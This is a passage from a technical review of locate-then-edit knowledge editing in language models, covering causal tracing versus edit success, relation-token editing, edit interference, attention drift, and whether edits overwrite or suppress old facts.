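They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact they restored feed-forward outputs five layers at a time and recorded the largest indirect effect at any token, $\mathrm{IE}_\ell$, as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed:

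$$T_\ell = \frac{\mathrm{IE}_\ell}{P_{\text{clean}}[o] - P_{\text{corrupted}}[o]}$$

They then edited the same fact with ROME at layer 6, its usual layer in GPT-J, and separately at eight other layers between 1 and 28. The rewrite score of an edit is the share of the possible gain that it achieves:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}[o^*] - P[o^*]}{1 - P[o^*]}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

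At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, sometimes in layers 1 to 3 and sometimes in layers 16 to 20. Editing in layers 4 to 9 still generally worked.

Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict rewrite scores from the choice of layer and the tracing effect. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds almost nothing to the prediction.

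ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, layer 28, so failures there probably account for most of the variation behind the 94.7%. With so many scores near the maximum, there was little variation left for tracing to predict. But this can't explain the whole result. For paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's scores, which left much more to predict, and adding the tracing effect still raised this only to 30.3%.

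The result was similar for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE questions, and when using the tracing effect at the last subject token instead of the largest effect. It also held for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, where choosing the wrong layer ought to matter most.

### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Tracing restores a true fact on a noisy input, whereas ROME installs a false one on a clean input. Hase and colleagues wondered whether this difference explained the result, so they tried four other editing tasks:

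- Tracing reversal makes the model answer the clean prompt as it had answered the noisy one.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true object.
- Fact amplification raises the probability of the true object further.
- Fact forcing adds noise to the subject, as tracing does, and edits the weights so that the model gives the true object anyway.

The table shows the percentage of variation in rewrite scores explained by the choice of layer alone, then by layer and tracing effect together.

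| Editing task | ROME | Constrained fine-tuning of five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a false fact | 94.7 → 94.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 → 31.0 | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Fact erasure | 85.7 → 85.8 | 69.8 → 70.0 |
| Fact amplification | 88.0 → 88.0 | 42.4 → 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2 → 42.5 | 63.4 → 66.6 |

Tracing helped most in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it added 3.2 percentage points. It added less in fact amplification, which also targets the true object but without noise, so the noise probably explains the stronger link in fact forcing. Fact forcing has little practical use, and even there Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

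In the erasure test, tracing added at most 0.3 points for any of the four editing methods. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a fact is stored in one place, because if a few layers stored "Seattle", changing them should be the easiest way to remove it.

### How both findings can hold

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in other layers. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong.

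Suppose six middle layers each add 1 to the lead of "Seattle" over "Paris", for a total of 6. Tracing would show the strongest effects in those layers. If an edit then adds 10 in favour of "Paris" and the later layers pass it on, "Paris" wins by 4 whether the edit is in layer 15, which added to the lead of "Seattle", or in layer 5, which did not.

Tracing thus measures which states carry information about Seattle in a particular run, but an edit's success depends on which weights can outweigh that information. Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test it, but it fits Oskin's finding that nearly inactive feed-forward units can take on a new rule.

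They also point out that it is surprising for edits to work at almost any layer, since layers aren't freely interchangeable and rearranging them arbitrarily does great damage to a transformer. Edits may work this widely partly because ROME optimises a separate edit vector for each layer it edits, and tests that vector on the layers that follow.

The best layer to edit depends on what the editor wants to preserve. When Hase and colleagues measured how well an edited model still predicted its old descriptions of the subject, late layers generally did better than early ones. On most other scores, early layers generally did better.

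### Choosing layers since 2023

Later work supports the view that the best layer to edit depends more on the model than on the fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a corrected version of ROME to edit facts from five datasets at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all the facts in a dataset at the single layer that worked best overall. The difference in edit success was not statistically significant in 5 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and it was small in most of the others.

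The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a set of biographical facts. There, the table also gives the success rate with layers chosen by tracing.

| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89.0 | 82.6 | 68.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.0 | 85.4 | 68.2 |

The comparison favours the single layer because Datta and colleagues chose it using results on the test facts. However, they report that a layer chosen using a separate dataset usually does nearly as well.

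Traces are also sensitive to wording. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for exploring localisation and editing, tracing places "Seattle" at layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" but at layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 12, 16 and 20. The weights are the same in every case, so an editor who relied on a single trace would change different matrices depending on the prompt's wording.

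Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) describes an editing method that changes the six consecutive layers with the largest total tracing effect. In Qwen3, the peak tracing effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, so a trace of the base model may not hold for the tuned version. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), layers chosen by tracing in Gemma3 did slightly better than the last three layers on most measures, and raised one generalisation score from 70.9 to 75.0. This is some evidence for tracing, but the last three layers are a weak baseline, and Datta and colleagues' results suggest that a well-chosen fixed layer would be harder to beat.

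### Editing at the relation instead of the subject

Tracing has also guided the choice of token. But an edit at a subject token such as "le" can't take account of a relation named later in the prompt, so it can affect other facts about the subject. When ROME changed GPT-2 XL's answer for Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, the model's answer for his club also changed, from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua.

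In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), who are not the IntAttn-Edit group, looked for a position that takes account of the relation. They repeated causal tracing with the noise on the relation's words instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a layer's output at the last relation token raised the answer's probability by 2.23 percentage points on average, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. The same position had the largest effect in GPT-J and Llama-2, although the effect in Llama-2 was tiny.

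They then applied the logit lens to that token. In GPT-2 XL, the share of top-ranked tokens that fit the relation rose until about layer 36 of 48. For a prompt about someone's native language, the top-ranked tokens at layer 35 included "English", "Arabic", "Sanskrit" and "Hindi". Removing feed-forward outputs reduced the share of fitting tokens much more than removing attention outputs did. Chughtai and colleagues found something similar in Pythia, where parts of the model promote many answers of the right type regardless of the subject.

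The trace is weak evidence that the relation's own words are special, because the last relation token in these prompts is also the last token of the prompt. The model predicts the answer there, so any trace would be likely to find a strong effect. To tell whether the effect comes from the relation's words or from their position, an experimenter would need prompts with neutral words after the relation.

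The editing results don't depend on that explanation. The method, RETS, takes its memory key from the last relation token and edits a later layer than ROME does (layer 36 in GPT-2 XL). By then attention has brought in information about the subject, so the key can reflect both. Because prompts about different subjects still give similar keys there, RETS adds a constraint to ROME's update:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,\big((C + K_r K_r^{\top})^{-1}k^*\big)^{\top}$$

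The columns of $K_r$ are memory keys from 20,000 CounterFact prompts, and including them steers the change away from directions that other subjects use.

Liu and colleagues added a test of relation specificity to CounterFact. The test prompts the edited model about a different relation of the same subject and checks whether the model's old answer is still more probable than o*. The unedited model scores 100 by construction.

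| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Other subjects | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without the constraint | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |

ROME's score of 41.1 indicates a serious weakness that doesn't show up in the standard CounterFact scores. In more than half of the tests, the new object had become more probable than the right answer to a question about something else. MEMIT did less damage when applied to single facts in GPT-2 XL, scoring 61.3, but it also scored lower than ROME on efficacy and paraphrases.

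RETS protects other relations but loses about 25 points on paraphrases, and the edited model's text is less fluent. On GPT-J, its average over the four scores is slightly below ROME's. Its score for other subjects may be too favourable, since the constraint uses keys from the same dataset as the test.

The keys help explain the losses. At the last relation token, prompts with the same relation but different subjects had keys whose cosine similarity averaged 0.54, while the average for the paraphrase prompts was 0.39. An edit built on such a key therefore affects prompts about other landmarks with the same wording more easily than prompts about the Space Needle with different wording.

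### Several edits to one subject

When ROME or MEMIT changes both the city and the architect of the Space Needle, it attaches the two edits to nearly the same memory key. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* that such edits interfere with each other.

The formula for ROME predicts this. Suppose a first edit has made the matrix return $v_1$ for the key $k_1$, and a second edit attaches $v_2$ to the key $k_2$. The output for the first key then becomes

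$$\hat{W}_2 k_1 = v_1 + \alpha\,(v_2 - \hat{W}_1 k_2), \qquad \alpha = \frac{k_2^{\top} C^{-1} k_1}{k_2^{\top} C^{-1} k_2}$$

Here α is the edit share, the fraction of the second edit's change that also reaches the first key. It should be small for unrelated subjects. If the keys are identical, α is 1 and $\hat{W}_1k_2$ equals $v_1$, so the output is $v_2$. Anything that survives of the first edit must then be in $v_2$, but the optimisation that produces $v_2$ has no term to preserve the new city.

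MEMIT can write both facts at once, but they still conflict. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a single edit moved the output two thirds of the way to its target. With two edits on the same key, the output moves by two fifths of the sum of both required changes, so each fact gets 40% of its own change mixed with 40% of the other's.

CounterFact rarely exposes the problem because it averages only 1.1 records per subject. Duan and colleagues therefore built S2RKE, a dataset with 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. They tested six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a relative of MEMIT, all did markedly worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different subject. The other three methods were barely affected, but they were less effective to begin with, so their performance had less room to fall.

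Duan and colleagues compared sequences whose first and last edits shared a subject with sequences where they didn't. The first edit scored much lower when the subject was shared, so later edits damage earlier ones. In a separate test with MEMIT on GPT-J, pairs of edits to the same subject had keys with a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit in such pairs failed more often.

That comparison alone can't separate the effect of similar keys from other effects of sharing a subject, but together with the formula it is strong evidence that similar keys cause the interference. A RETS key changes with the relation, so edits at the relation token might interfere less. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time.

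### Does the last subject token matter without a causal mask?

Tracing and editing may favour "le", the last token of "Space Needle", only because the causal mask makes it the first position that can attend to the whole name. Masked diffusion models offer a way to check this. They generate an answer by starting with a row of mask tokens and replacing them step by step, in any order. Every token can attend to every other token, so even "Space" can draw on the whole name and the question after it.

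Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two masked diffusion models with ordinary models of similar size. They paired LLaDA (8 billion parameters), which was trained from scratch as a diffusion model, with LLaMA-3-8B. They paired Dream (7 billion) with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights were Dream's starting point.

In all four models, noise-based tracing found the main early effect in the early to middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. For facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was only 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's.

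Park and Jo then edited 500 facts at once with a version of MEMIT that takes its keys from prompts with mask tokens at the end. In both LLaDA and Dream, edits worked best at the last subject token, fairly well at the first, and much worse after the subject. They repeated the test on three more diffusion models, with these percentages of successful edits:

| Model | First subject token | Last subject token | Next token | Answer position |
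|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 68 | 95 | 41 | 52 |
| DiffuLLaMA | 65 | 96 | 33 | 0 |
| DiffuGPT-m | 62 | 91 | 65 | 25 |

The best place to edit can therefore be "le" even when the model runs without a causal mask. However, Dream, DiffuLLaMA and DiffuGPT-m began as ordinary models and may have kept a preference they learned under a causal mask. LLaDA is better evidence because it was never trained with one. LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA, so it isn't an independent case.

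The table also somewhat favours the last subject token, because Park and Jo chose each model's layers using edits at that position. Other tokens might need different layers, as RETS's use of late layers suggests. It is still unclear why, in a model with two-way attention, edits should work best at the end of a name. One possible reason is that the most distinctive part of an English name, such as the surname, often comes last. Names in languages with a different order could be used to test this.

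In DiffuGPT-m, the tracing effect is strongest at the first subject token, but edits there succeed in only 62% of cases, compared with 91% at the last subject token. This mismatch resembles Hase and colleagues' result for layers. Across groups of layers, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in layers with little tracing effect. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying edits in them.

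An edit made in a good location can still fail. On a dataset with longer answers, LLaDA's success rate fell from 92% for one-token objects to 27% for four-token objects, and Dream's fell from 97% to 34%. LLaMA-3 still reached 89% with four tokens. The drops came from the edit vector, which Park and Jo had optimised with every answer token masked. LLaDA and Dream fill in a long answer over several steps, and the optimisation hadn't included partly filled answers. In a controlled test on LLaDA, revealing one correct token caused 33% to 53% of previously successful edits to fail. When the target was "trance", the model sometimes produced "dance", with the second token right and the first wrong. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation raised LLaDA's success rate on four-token objects to 73% with the edit in the same location.

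### The case for keeping the last subject token

Defenders of locate-then-edit methods can accept most of these results. ROME uses averages from tracing to choose one layer and one kind of token for all facts, rather than tracing each fact before editing it, and edits at that site work well. Hase and colleagues themselves credit tracing with drawing attention to the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token. They also note that ROME does better there, on average, than at other tokens.

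Results from newer models also support the choice of token. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) used tracing and found the strongest effects at the last subject token in GPT-J, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. The layers were less uniform. In GPT-J, the effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13 to 15 for particular instances of it.

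This defence is convincing as a practical argument, but it gives up the stronger claim that a trace of one fact reveals where to edit that fact. It also relies on averages to justify the choice of token. Hase and colleagues say that a fact-by-fact comparison would be better evidence that tracing predicts the best token, but they didn't run one. Such a comparison could test whether edits at "Windows" work better than edits at "Player" for names like "Windows Media Player", where GPT-2 XL's trace is strongest at the first word.

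RETS also complicates the defence, because its edits at the relation token work just as well on the original prompt. An edit at "le" carries over to most rewordings of the question but often disturbs other facts about the Space Needle. An edit at the end of "is located in the city of" disturbs fewer of those facts but carries over to fewer rewordings.

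## What a weight edit does to attention in later layers

Wherever an editor attaches an edit, the new fact has to reach the end of the prompt through later attention layers. ROME leaves the weights of these layers alone but changes their inputs. The resulting changes in attention help explain which other answers an edit disturbs, and they are central to a dispute over whether an edit replaces the old fact or only outweighs it.

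### From the edited matrix to later keys and values

A rank-one edit in layer ℓ changes the feed-forward output at position i by

$$\Delta m_i = \alpha(k_i)\,\delta, \qquad \delta = v^* - Wk^*$$

Here δ is the change that the edit requires at its own key, and α(k_i) is the edit share at position i. The edit therefore moves the vector at every position along δ, or in the opposite direction if the share is negative, by an amount proportional to the share. At "le" the share is close to 1, but not exactly 1 because ROME averages k* over several prefixes. If the share at "city" is 0.05, the vector there moves by 5% of δ.

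The attention sublayer of layer ℓ reads the residual stream before the feed-forward sublayer adds its output. All attention keys and values up to and including layer ℓ therefore stay exactly as they were. An edit in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL first affects attention in layer 19, where the keys and values shift by

$$\Delta k^{\text{att}}_i = W_K\big[\gamma(x_i + \alpha(k_i)\delta) - \gamma(x_i)\big]$$

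$$\Delta v^{\text{att}}_i = W_V\big[\gamma(x_i + \alpha(k_i)\delta) - \gamma(x_i)\big]$$

where $x_i$ is the stream that would have arrived without the edit and γ is the normalisation step. A KV cache that the model filled before the edit still holds the old vectors for these layers, so the model has to process that text again.

Because γ rescales the vector to a standard size, the shift isn't proportional to the edit share. Suppose the stream at "le" has length 10 and δ is at right angles to it. If δ has length 10, the sum has length 14.1, and normalisation shrinks the stream's old contents to about 71% of their former size. If δ has length 30, they shrink to 32%. A large edit can therefore make the old contents of "le" smaller in the input to every later layer, although the stream still contains them.

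From the next layer on, the change no longer follows a single direction. Later feed-forward layers respond to the altered vector at "le", and tokens after "le" change because they attend to it. Their queries change too. (MEMIT edits several layers, so the attention layers between them already receive part of the change.)

### More attention, or a different value

The edit can affect a head at "of" in two ways. If the new key at "le" matches the head's query better, the head attends more to "le". The head also receives a new value from "le", even if its attention to "le" doesn't change.

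When the score of one position rises by Δs and the other scores stay the same, its attention weight changes from A to

$$A' = \frac{A\,e^{\Delta s}}{1 - A + A\,e^{\Delta s}}$$

Raising a position's pre-softmax score by 1 increases its attention weight from 0.10 to 0.272/1.172, or about 0.23. The other positions together fall from 0.90 to 0.77, so each loses about 15% of its weight.

In a made-up case, the old value at "le" would add 4 to the logit of "Seattle" at full attention, and the new one would add 5 to the logit of "Paris". The head then writes:

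| | Attention weight 0.10 | Attention weight 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Old value | 0.40 to "Seattle" | 0.93 to "Seattle" |
| New value | 0.50 to "Paris" | 1.16 to "Paris" |

More attention to "le" without a new value would raise the "Seattle" logit, because attention amplifies whatever "le" carries. A head with the old weight of 0.10 would also add 1.16 to the "Paris" logit if the new value were strong enough to add 11.6 at full attention. Measuring only what a head adds to a logit therefore can't show whether the head attends more to "le" or reads a stronger value from it.

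ROME's search for v* favours any vector that makes "Paris" more probable, including one that does so simply by drawing extra attention from later heads.

### Attention drift

Edited models attend more to the last subject token, and this damages answers that should have stayed the same. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this change attention drift in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. They edited 1,683 facts one at a time and tested the edits with two kinds of prompt that mention the edited subject. One kind asks about a different relation, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower after an edit has changed its location to New York. The other places the edited fact before an unfinished sentence about a related subject: "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in".

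In GPT-J, ROME lowered the score on other relations from 79.7 to 11.9 and the score on neighbour prompts placed after the edited sentence from 62.0 to 30.4. The ordinary neighbourhood score, whose prompts don't mention the edited subject, fell by only about two points.

The edit lowered the probability of the right answer on neighbour prompts by 5.26 percentage points. To find where this drop arises, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model on those prompts, stored its internal outputs and copied them into the unedited model, six layers at a time. Copying feed-forward outputs lowered the probability by up to 4.59 points, mostly near the edited layer. Copying attention outputs at the last token in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points.

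An attention output combines weights and values, so the next analysis covered the attention weights alone. The more the last token's attention pattern had changed, the more probable o* was, with correlations of 0.62 for other relations and 0.49 for neighbours. Extra attention to the last subject token, measured in the head where it grew most, predicted the errors somewhat better than changes in attention to all other tokens did. The size of the hidden state after the edit predicted them less well (0.31 and 0.01). These correlations can't establish that the attention drift caused the errors, since a stronger edit could produce both.

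A patching experiment by Wang and colleagues provides better evidence. They recorded the unedited model's attention weights on each prompt and inserted them into ten consecutive layers of the edited model, leaving the edited model's value vectors in place. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of o* by 54.0% on one kind of prompt and by 89.6% on the other. Resetting only the attention score between the last token of the prompt and the last token of the edited subject helped almost as much. So a large part of the damage on these prompts comes from how much the model attends to the subject.

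Their fix, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to ROME's search for v*. It penalises changes in the attention patterns of heads that attend to the last subject token more than any head in the same layer did before the edit. Applying the penalty to all heads worked less well, so some drift seems to be harmless or even useful.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Other relations | Neighbours after the edited sentence |
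|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Unedited | 20.9 | 17.7 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| | ROME | 99.9 | 99.6 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| | ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.4 | 27.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 9.4 | 9.5 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| | ROME | 99.9 | 99.5 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| | ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.9 | 47.7 | 58.5 |

The score on other relations improves but remains far below the unedited model's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the edit may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. The new value at "le" would have the same effect, because a head that attends to "le" as much as before receives "Paris" from it even when the question is about the architect.

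SADR also costs more than the success scores suggest. In GPT-J, the average probability of o* on paraphrased prompts fell from 76.9% to 53.7%.

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing whether edits need the extra attention to succeed, using 100 ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. They blocked gradients through the attention weights during the search for v*, so the search could improve what heads read from "le" but couldn't optimise for heads attending to it more. The results split into two groups of about equal size. In one group, o* still reached a probability above 95%, and the score on neighbours after the edited sentence was 40.3, compared with 16.0 for ordinary ROME. In the other, efficacy fell from 98.4 to 71.4. Ordinary ROME also tended to produce more drift on the facts that were harder to edit this way, with a correlation of 0.748.

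So for about half the facts, the search doesn't need to target attention. The experiment can't show that these edits work without drift, because blocking a gradient doesn't hold the attention weights constant, and they may still have risen as a side effect of the new vector.

### When the old answer comes back

Attention can also undermine an edit. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) use the term "superficial editing" for edits that succeed on the plain prompt but fail when certain text precedes it. After an edit that made Donald Trump the US president, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to the plain prompt, but not when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before it. They also used a Wikipedia summary of the old object and repetitions of its name as prefixes.

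On Xie and colleagues' version of CounterFact, ROME-edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct went back to the old object in 55.0% of cases when the prefix was a Wikipedia summary and in 38.4% when it was a question. AlphaEdit did worse with the summary, at 72.5%, and slightly better with the question, at 34.5%. These figures don't measure how often edits fail in general, because they built the dataset from cases in which a prefix had already made a ROME-edited model return to its old answer.

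They traced the failures by copying states from the run with the prefix into the run without it. At the last subject token, copying had an effect in earlier layers, mainly by making the new object less likely. The prefix can affect this position because it comes before the subject. For instance, it may move the memory key at "le" away from k* and so reduce the edit share. But the new object still ranked above the old one under the logit lens at that token in the earlier layers, so the old fact had not returned there.

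At the last token of the prompt, states copied from later layers made the old object more likely than the new one. To find the heads responsible, Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output and switched off the heads that gave the old object a probability above 0.1. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME, switching off these heads lowered the old object's probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new object's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old object remained more likely than the new one in all six combinations of model and editor, so these heads explain only part of the reversal.

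They then split each head's output matrix into separate output directions by singular value decomposition. For a single attended input x, the head writes a weighted sum of these directions:

$$W_O x = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \sigma_i\, v_i^{\top} x$$

Here $u_i$ is an output direction, $v_i$ is the input direction that triggers it (not an attention value), and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. Removing the 5% of directions that most favoured the old object lowered its probability from 61.4% to 52.8% in the same model. Xie and colleagues conclude that these directions encode the original knowledge.

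The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because every prefix contains or describes the old object. A head that copies names from earlier in the text would write "Joe Biden" after such a prefix without storing anything about the presidency. The decomposition can't exclude this, since the weights $\lambda_i$ depend on the head's input. A prefix that repeats a different politician's name would be a useful control. If the same heads then wrote that name, they would be copying it.

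### Attribution after the edit

*The Anatomy of an Edit* looks for the components that carry a successful edit instead of those that carried the original fact. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, in which the prompt states the new fact and the weights stay the same. For each layer's attention and feed-forward output, they measured the contribution C to the log-probability of a token y, and compared it before and after the edit:

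$$\Delta C(y) = C^{\text{edit}}(y) - C^{\text{base}}(y)$$

The shift towards o* came mostly from attention in the middle and late layers. Feed-forward layers added little to it in GPT-2 XL and somewhat more in LLaMA2-7B. In the middle layers, attention and feed-forward outputs both reduced support for the old object.

For ROME, the first result was almost guaranteed, because attribution at the last token assigns credit to the heads that contribute "Paris", whether or not they attend to "le" more than before the edit. The result also isn't specific to changed weights, because in-context editing produced a similar pattern.

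The researchers used the result to design a steering method, MEGA, which changes the model's internal vectors while it runs, without changing its weights. They collect vectors from prompts that produce the old answer and prompts that produce the new one, over a range of middle and late layers. They reduce these vectors to 512 dimensions and fit a linear map with an offset, h ↦ Ah + b, that maps the first group onto the second. When a separate detector classifies a prompt as concerning the edited fact, MEGA applies the map to the residual stream where the attention outputs enter it.

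On 120 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, MEGA scored 0.99 on the edited prompt and 0.93 on paraphrases, against 1.00 and 0.80 for ROME. On two tests with prompts that cast doubt on the new fact, MEGA scored 1.00 on both, while ROME scored 0.36 and 0.07.

These scores are weak evidence for steering at the locations that attribution identifies. SAKE, an earlier method that steers only the last layer, scored 0.99 on both doubt tests and averaged 0.93 over all five measures, compared with MEGA's 0.96. Both methods use the same kind of detector, which may explain much of their advantage over ROME. On a second dataset, which tests the implications of an edit, MEGA's average equalled SAKE's in GPT-2 XL (0.50) and was below ROME's in LLaMA2-7B (0.42 against 0.50).

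### One mask that reverses many edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* offers the boldest account of what edits do to attention. The researchers suspected that all ROME and MEMIT edits depend on the same few positions in the edited matrix, whatever fact they change. To find these positions they trained a mask K, a table of zeros and ones as large as the matrix, and multiplied it entry by entry with each edited matrix:

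$$\hat{W}_{\text{masked}} = \hat{W} \odot K$$

A zero removes the weight at that position. The researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits from ten CounterFact relations. Training rewarded masks that made the old object more probable than the new one by a clear margin, and penalised masks that removed more than 10% of the weights or moved the model's predictions away from the original model's. The researchers then applied the mask to 1,700 held-out edits from the same relations.

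The MEMIT experiment inserted 1,000 facts at once, trained the mask on the last edited layer only, and tested it on 1,000 other facts. In the table, an edit counts as reversed if the old object is again more probable than the new one. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Editor and model | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Same top answer as the original model | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
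|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the old object in at most 7.2% of cases. In Meng and colleagues' tests, the unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the true object in about 78% of CounterFact cases, so a reversal rate of 82% is about as high as one could expect. On ten relations left out of training, the ROME mask still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2.

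The mask also hinders new edits. When the researchers kept it active while ROME edited the model, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

To explain these results, they used the logit lens to split the object's logit into contributions from each layer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited feed-forward layer contributed 4.55 to the new object's logit, whereas the same layer in the unedited model contributed 0.13 to the original object's. Attention contributions then rose sharply in later layers. In LLaMA-3.2, the rise came later, in layers 19 to 21. Feed-forward contributions after the edited layer were broadly similar for old and new facts. With the mask, the attention peaks shrank or disappeared.

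The researchers conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. In their account, the edit produces an amplified signal that attracts too much attention in later layers, and this "overattention" stops the old fact from reaching the output.

### Suppressed or overwritten?

The experiment is good evidence that the old facts survive somewhere in the model. A single mask can't contain the right answers for 1,700 subjects, almost none of which were used to train it, so "Seattle" must come from the remaining weights. This is unsurprising, since ROME changes one matrix and tracing suggests that several middle layers contribute to recall. The result is also compatible with overwriting inside the edited matrix, which by construction returns v* for k* instead of its old output. Whether an edit "overwrites" a fact depends on whether the term refers to the matrix or the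 whole model.

The claim about attention is much less well supported, because the study measures what attention adds to a logit, not how much the heads attend. An edit that injects a signal 35 times larger than usual would raise attention's contribution even if every attention weight stayed fixed. Wang and colleagues measured attention weights and found that they rise, but didn't show that this rise makes an edit succeed.

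Normalisation could also cause the suppression, because after a very large edit it scales down the old contents of "le" even if attention weights don't change. This would fit the mask's effect on a few edits that had severely damaged the model. In the worst case, the edit had raised perplexity to 21.8 million, and the mask reduced it to 55. No published result distinguishes this explanation from the others.

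The mask also does more than undo an edit, because it deletes both the original weight and the update added to it. At the masked positions in GPT-2 XL, the average update was only a tenth as large as across the whole matrix (1.85 against 18.47), so most of the edit lies elsewhere. The researchers also tried simpler selection rules, including one that chose the largest edited weights. Setting those weights to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their original values did, so removing original weights can by itself shift the answer back.

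The MEMIT results suggest the same thing. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT spreads its change over five layers, and the mask acts on only one of them. If each layer supplies about a fifth of the change, cancelling that layer's update would leave about four fifths in place, yet the mask reverses 74% of unseen edits. The mask may therefore be counteracting the edit more than removing it. Restoring the original weights at the masked positions, instead of deleting them, would test this. The study reports such a comparison only for the simpler rules.

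The drop from 98% to 38% does not show that edits need the masked weights. ROME's formula assumes that the whole update reaches the output. If the mask then deletes part of the update, the matrix no longer returns v*, and the edit can fail for that reason alone. An editor that accounted for the mask could still produce v* at "le" using only unmasked weights, though it might disturb other facts more. In GPT-2 XL, each coordinate of the output depends on 6,400 weights, and about a quarter of them remain unmasked even for the most heavily masked coordinate. One unmasked weight with a non-zero input is enough to set a coordinate to any chosen value for a given key.

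The claim could be tested directly by running the edited model on "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with the unedited model's attention weights in all later layers. If the model still answered "Paris", the new value at "le" would be enough to produce the edited answer, and overattention would be a side effect. If it answered "Seattle", the edit would depend on the extra attention. Wang and colleagues patched attention in this way only on prompts whose answers should not have changed, and *One Mask to Rule Them All* includes no such test, so the question is still open. The edits that reached 95% with blocked gradients suggest that the answer may vary by fact.

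### Edits that don't reach the next step of reasoning

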